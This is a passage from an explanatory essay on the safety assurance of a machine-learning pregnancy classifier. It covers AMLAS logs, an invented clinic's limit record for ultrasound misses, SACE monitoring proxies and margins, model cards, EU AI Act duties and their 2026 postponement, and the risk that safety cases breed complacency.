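The AMLAS logs record decisions as well as results, so a reviewer can see why the team believed its evidence was sufficient. The data generation log covers how the team collected, cleaned and added to the data. For naive Bayes, it should include how the team treated missing scans and who decided the labels. The model development log would contain the smoothing constant, the threshold and the reasons for both. The verification log lists the tests, the reason for each and the measures that kept the verification data from the developers.

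The 2021 edition also has an erroneous behaviour log, which lists the predicted wrong outputs and bad inputs that the rest of the system will have to tolerate. In the 2025 account, the deployment stage instead has a deployment assumptions log, which lists what must remain true in use, such as the type of sensor, the software libraries and the expected mix of inputs. A reviewer needs both kinds of information, because an assumption such as "the scan works normally" is useful only if the reviewer also knows what happens if the assumption fails.

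### A limit record for scan misses

A limit record collects this information for one operating condition. The record below covers the share of pregnancies that the scan misses. The clinic and its data are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Share of pregnancies that the scan misses |
| Requirement | The classifier detects at least 90% of pregnancies |
| Measured limit | 16.7% |
| Evidence | 1,500 consecutive pregnancies at two clinics. The scan missed 150, and both hormone tests were positive in 60 of those |
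| Confidence | 95% confidence that the limit is at least 15.0% |
| Approved range | Up to 12% |
| Known gaps | No cases from a faulty scanner; one brand each of urine and blood test |
| Detection in use | Alarm if the scan missed 50 or more of the latest batch of 400 confirmed pregnancies. Early warning if the scan is negative for 45 or more of 400 patients with two positive hormone tests |
| Action beyond the limit | Withhold every "not pregnant" answer, repeat the scan on another machine, and treat the patient as possibly pregnant until a doctor rules it out |
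| Return to normal use | The cause is known and fixed, and the next 400 confirmed pregnancies include fewer than 45 misses |
| Owner | Head of the ultrasound department |
| Reassess when | An alarm occurs; the scanner, a test brand, the threshold or the learned probabilities change; or 12 months have passed |

The classifier detects a pregnancy that the scan misses only if both hormone tests are positive. In the clinic's data, both were positive in 60 of the 150 pregnancies that the scan missed, or 40%. If the scan misses a share m of all pregnancies, the classifier therefore misses a share 0.6m, which reaches 10% when m is 16.7%. The earlier estimate of 18.8% assumed that the three tests err independently, but this one doesn't need that assumption because it uses data from pregnancies that the scan actually missed.

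The 40% is an estimate based on 60 out of 150. The clinic can be 95% confident that the true share is at least 33.3%, which would put the limit at 15.0%. The approved range stops at 12% to leave room for slow detection and for patients unlike those in the sample.

The record's owner should be someone who can act on it, such as the head of ultrasound. A data scientist may understand the record better, but can't take a scanner out of service.

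The abdominal pain program from Leeds would have needed a similar record of how doctors define each finding. Its developers knew that doctors had to define the findings consistently, but a hospital installing it would have needed a figure for how much doctors' definitions could differ before the program's diagnoses became unreliable.

### Noticing that the limit has passed

AMLAS covers one learned component, while its companion, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system, including what happens when that system leaves the conditions it was approved for. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, point out that a system can't respond to leaving its approved conditions unless it detects that it has left them. The hospital's classifier has the same problem, even though it isn't autonomous in the way a driverless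 car is, because nothing in its output changes when the scan gets worse.

Engineers often can't directly measure the condition that matters, so they use a proxy. In one SACE example, a car is approved for rain up to a certain intensity, and it uses the point at which its windscreen wipers switch to fast as the boundary. This works because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the approved maximum.

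The clinic learns the scan's true miss rate only as pregnancies are confirmed, which may take weeks. If the alarm is set at 50 misses per batch of 400 pregnancies, a scan that misses 15% has a 93% chance of setting it off in a given batch. A scan that misses the usual 10% would cause a false alarm in about 6% of batches.

Even this measurement can be too low. Suppose the scan misses 15% of pregnancies, but a third of the patients it misses go to another clinic and never report back. The clinic would record a miss rate of only 10.5%, and the alarm would probably not go off. The clinic should therefore contact a random sample of patients with negative scans instead of waiting for them to return.

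The early warning is faster because it needs no follow-up. More than 99% of patients with two positive hormone tests are pregnant, so a negative scan in this group usually means the scan missed a pregnancy. Normally, about 9% of the group would have negative scans. If the scan missed 15% of pregnancies, and still missed them in the same kinds of patient, that share would rise to about 13%.

But the early warning can fail to show a drop in the classifier's detection rate. Suppose a new operator has trouble with early pregnancies, in which the hormone tests are often negative too. The scan's miss rate rises from 10% to 15%, and all the additional missed patients have at least one negative hormone test. None of them are in the group the clinic is watching, so the share of negative scans in that group stays at 9%. Meanwhile, the classifier's detection rate falls from 94% to 89%, below the requirement.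 The clinic can't rely on this proxy alone, because it doesn't detect the misses that the hormone tests can't make up for.

SACE also recommends margins, because measurements are noisy and late. A drone approved for winds below 15 km/h might use 12 km/h as its own boundary. Near a boundary, a system can also switch rapidly between its normal and restricted modes. To prevent this, Hawkins and colleagues suggest making it easier to enter the restricted mode than to leave it. In the limit record, the alarm therefore triggers at 50 misses, and normal use resumes only when there are fewer than 45.

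### What to do beyond the limit

SACE calls the response a minimum risk strategy. Sometimes the system can return to its approved conditions, as when an underwater vehicle that has gone too deep rises again. A car can't change extreme weather, so it needs another way to reduce the danger.

Handing control to a person is a common choice, but it takes time. SACE gives the example of drivers who needed around 35 seconds to steer an autonomous car steadily after taking over. People also find it hard to watch a system that rarely needs them, and they lose skill through lack of practice, even though they have to take over in the situations that require the most skill.

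The clinic has more time to respond than a driver, but its staff can handle only so many scans. If the scan misses 15% of pregnancies, the classifier will output "not pregnant" for about 205 of every 1,000 patients, and the limit record requires a second scan for all of them. A clinic with room for only 50 would have to delay treatment or ignore its own rule. Before approving the record, the reviewer should check that the clinic could do that many second scans. The second scan must also use a different machine, since a faulty machine would probably miss many of the same pregnancies again.

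### The uncertainty that remains

The 95% confidence level in the limit record covers only sampling error. It holds only if next year's patients resemble the 1,500 in the study, and it doesn't account for the chance that the team left an important condition off its list. On this evidence, confidence that the whole system is safe must be lower than 95%, and nobody can calculate how much lower.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, examine the causes of such uncertainty in safety arguments for autonomous AI systems. They argue that conventional methods leave gaps in assurance compared with what engineers expect of other safety-critical systems. They propose combining several extensions to those methods, but claim only that this may partly reduce the gaps. That caution seems right, because more test cases would narrow the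 range around 16.7% but wouldn't reveal that a hospital had changed its blood test.

The AMLAS safety case also assumes that the wider safety process identified the right requirements for the component. If the hospital never considered harmful drugs, the team could prove that the classifier meets all its requirements and still miss the most important danger. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that AMLAS must be combined with guidance on the whole system, such as SACE or, for road vehicles, the standard ISO 21448.

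### Model cards

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model. It describes what the model is for, how it was evaluated, how well it performs for different groups and under different conditions, and any known caveats. Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2019.

A good model card would help the hospital's reviewer, for example by giving separate detection rates for early and late pregnancies. But many organisations might use the same model in different systems, so the model's developers usually can't know what a wrong answer will lead to. A card could correctly state that the classifier detects 94.7% of pregnancies and does worse with poor scans, but the hospital would still need to know how poor a scan can be, how staff would notice and who has to act. The limit record could therefore cite the card as evidence, but not be replaced by it.

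### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its introductory text excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. A naive Bayes classifier that learns its probabilities from data therefore probably counts. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition give a trained spam detector as an example of supervised learning. They also exclude some very simple prediction systems, so a borderline case needs legal advice.

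If doctors had written the three-test classifier's decision rule themselves, the program would probably fall outside the Act, even though it would make the same eight decisions and have the same limits. A safety reviewer should want a record of those limits in either case.

Most of the relevant duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary spam filter isn't one. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust to an "appropriate" level throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy and how the provider measured them. The article sets no minimum levels, but it directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

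Declaring only overall accuracy would be inadequate because it wouldn't show how often the three-test classifier's "not pregnant" answers are wrong. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires the instructions to state the expected accuracy and describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A scan that misses more than 12% of pregnancies would be one such circumstance. The limit record could supply the figure and the evidence, but the Act doesn't prescribe a record in this form, with a measured point of failure for each condition.

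These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them:

- For stand-alone systems in listed areas, they apply from 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these areas include education and credit assessment, so the date is relevant to classifiers of university or loan applicants like those described earlier.
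- For AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The hospital's classifier would probably belong here if its device class requires an outside assessment.

The hospital can't wait until 2028 to consider safety, because medical-device law already applies. Details of the AI Act's requirements are still to come. In July 2026, the Commission had yet to issue guidelines on risk management and quality management, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The amendment simplifies documentation for smaller companies, but that is a poor reason to leave out a limit, because a small clinic's scanner can fail as badly as a large hospital's.

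### Can a safety case make people less careful?

Critics of safety cases argue that a long, well-organised document can persuade people that a system is safe when it isn't. The people who write safety cases usually want approval, so they look for evidence that the system is safe, and reviewers may check that every section is complete without asking whether the argument is sound.

In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

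A classifier's safety case can involve the same mistake. A team that already believes in its classifier can choose easy test cases, set the approved range after seeing the results, or describe a gap so vaguely that nobody investigates it. Precise figures may make this worse, since "at least 15.0%" looks more certain than the evidence justifies.

Independent testing is the best protection against biased evidence, as long as the testers can choose their own cases and report to someone other than the developers. It is less effective at finding hazards the developers missed, because testers often start from the same list of hazards.

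Stating the gaps also helps, because a reviewer who reads "no cases from a faulty scanner" can refuse approval until the team has some. SCSC does this for its own guidance, stating that it doesn't yet consider the objectives proven in use. But listing gaps only helps if somebody has the authority to delay deployment because of them.

Monitoring can reveal hazards that nobody listed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had used AMLAS. After it went into use, staff found a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly identify cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. A measure based only on correct diagnoses would have counted those cases as successes. The team then revised its hazard analysis. This supports monitoring, but it also shows that following AMLAS before deployment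 hadn't been enough.

There is little evidence on whether AMLAS prevents accidents. Teams have applied it to a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, an emergency braking system for cars and a satellite system that detects wildfires. These applications show that engineers can use the method to produce a safety case. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works and list monitoring and the choice of precise safety measures among the open questions.

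A limit record is easier to prove wrong than a general claim that the classifier is safe. If the scan misses only 13% of pregnancies next year and the classifier detects 88% of them overall, the measured limit no longer holds, regardless of the rest of the safety case. Reviewers can also test the record before deployment. They could feed the monitoring software a month of results in which the scan misses 20% of pregnancies, and check whether the alarm sounds, whether it reaches the head of ultrasound, and whether staff withhold the "not pregnant" answers.
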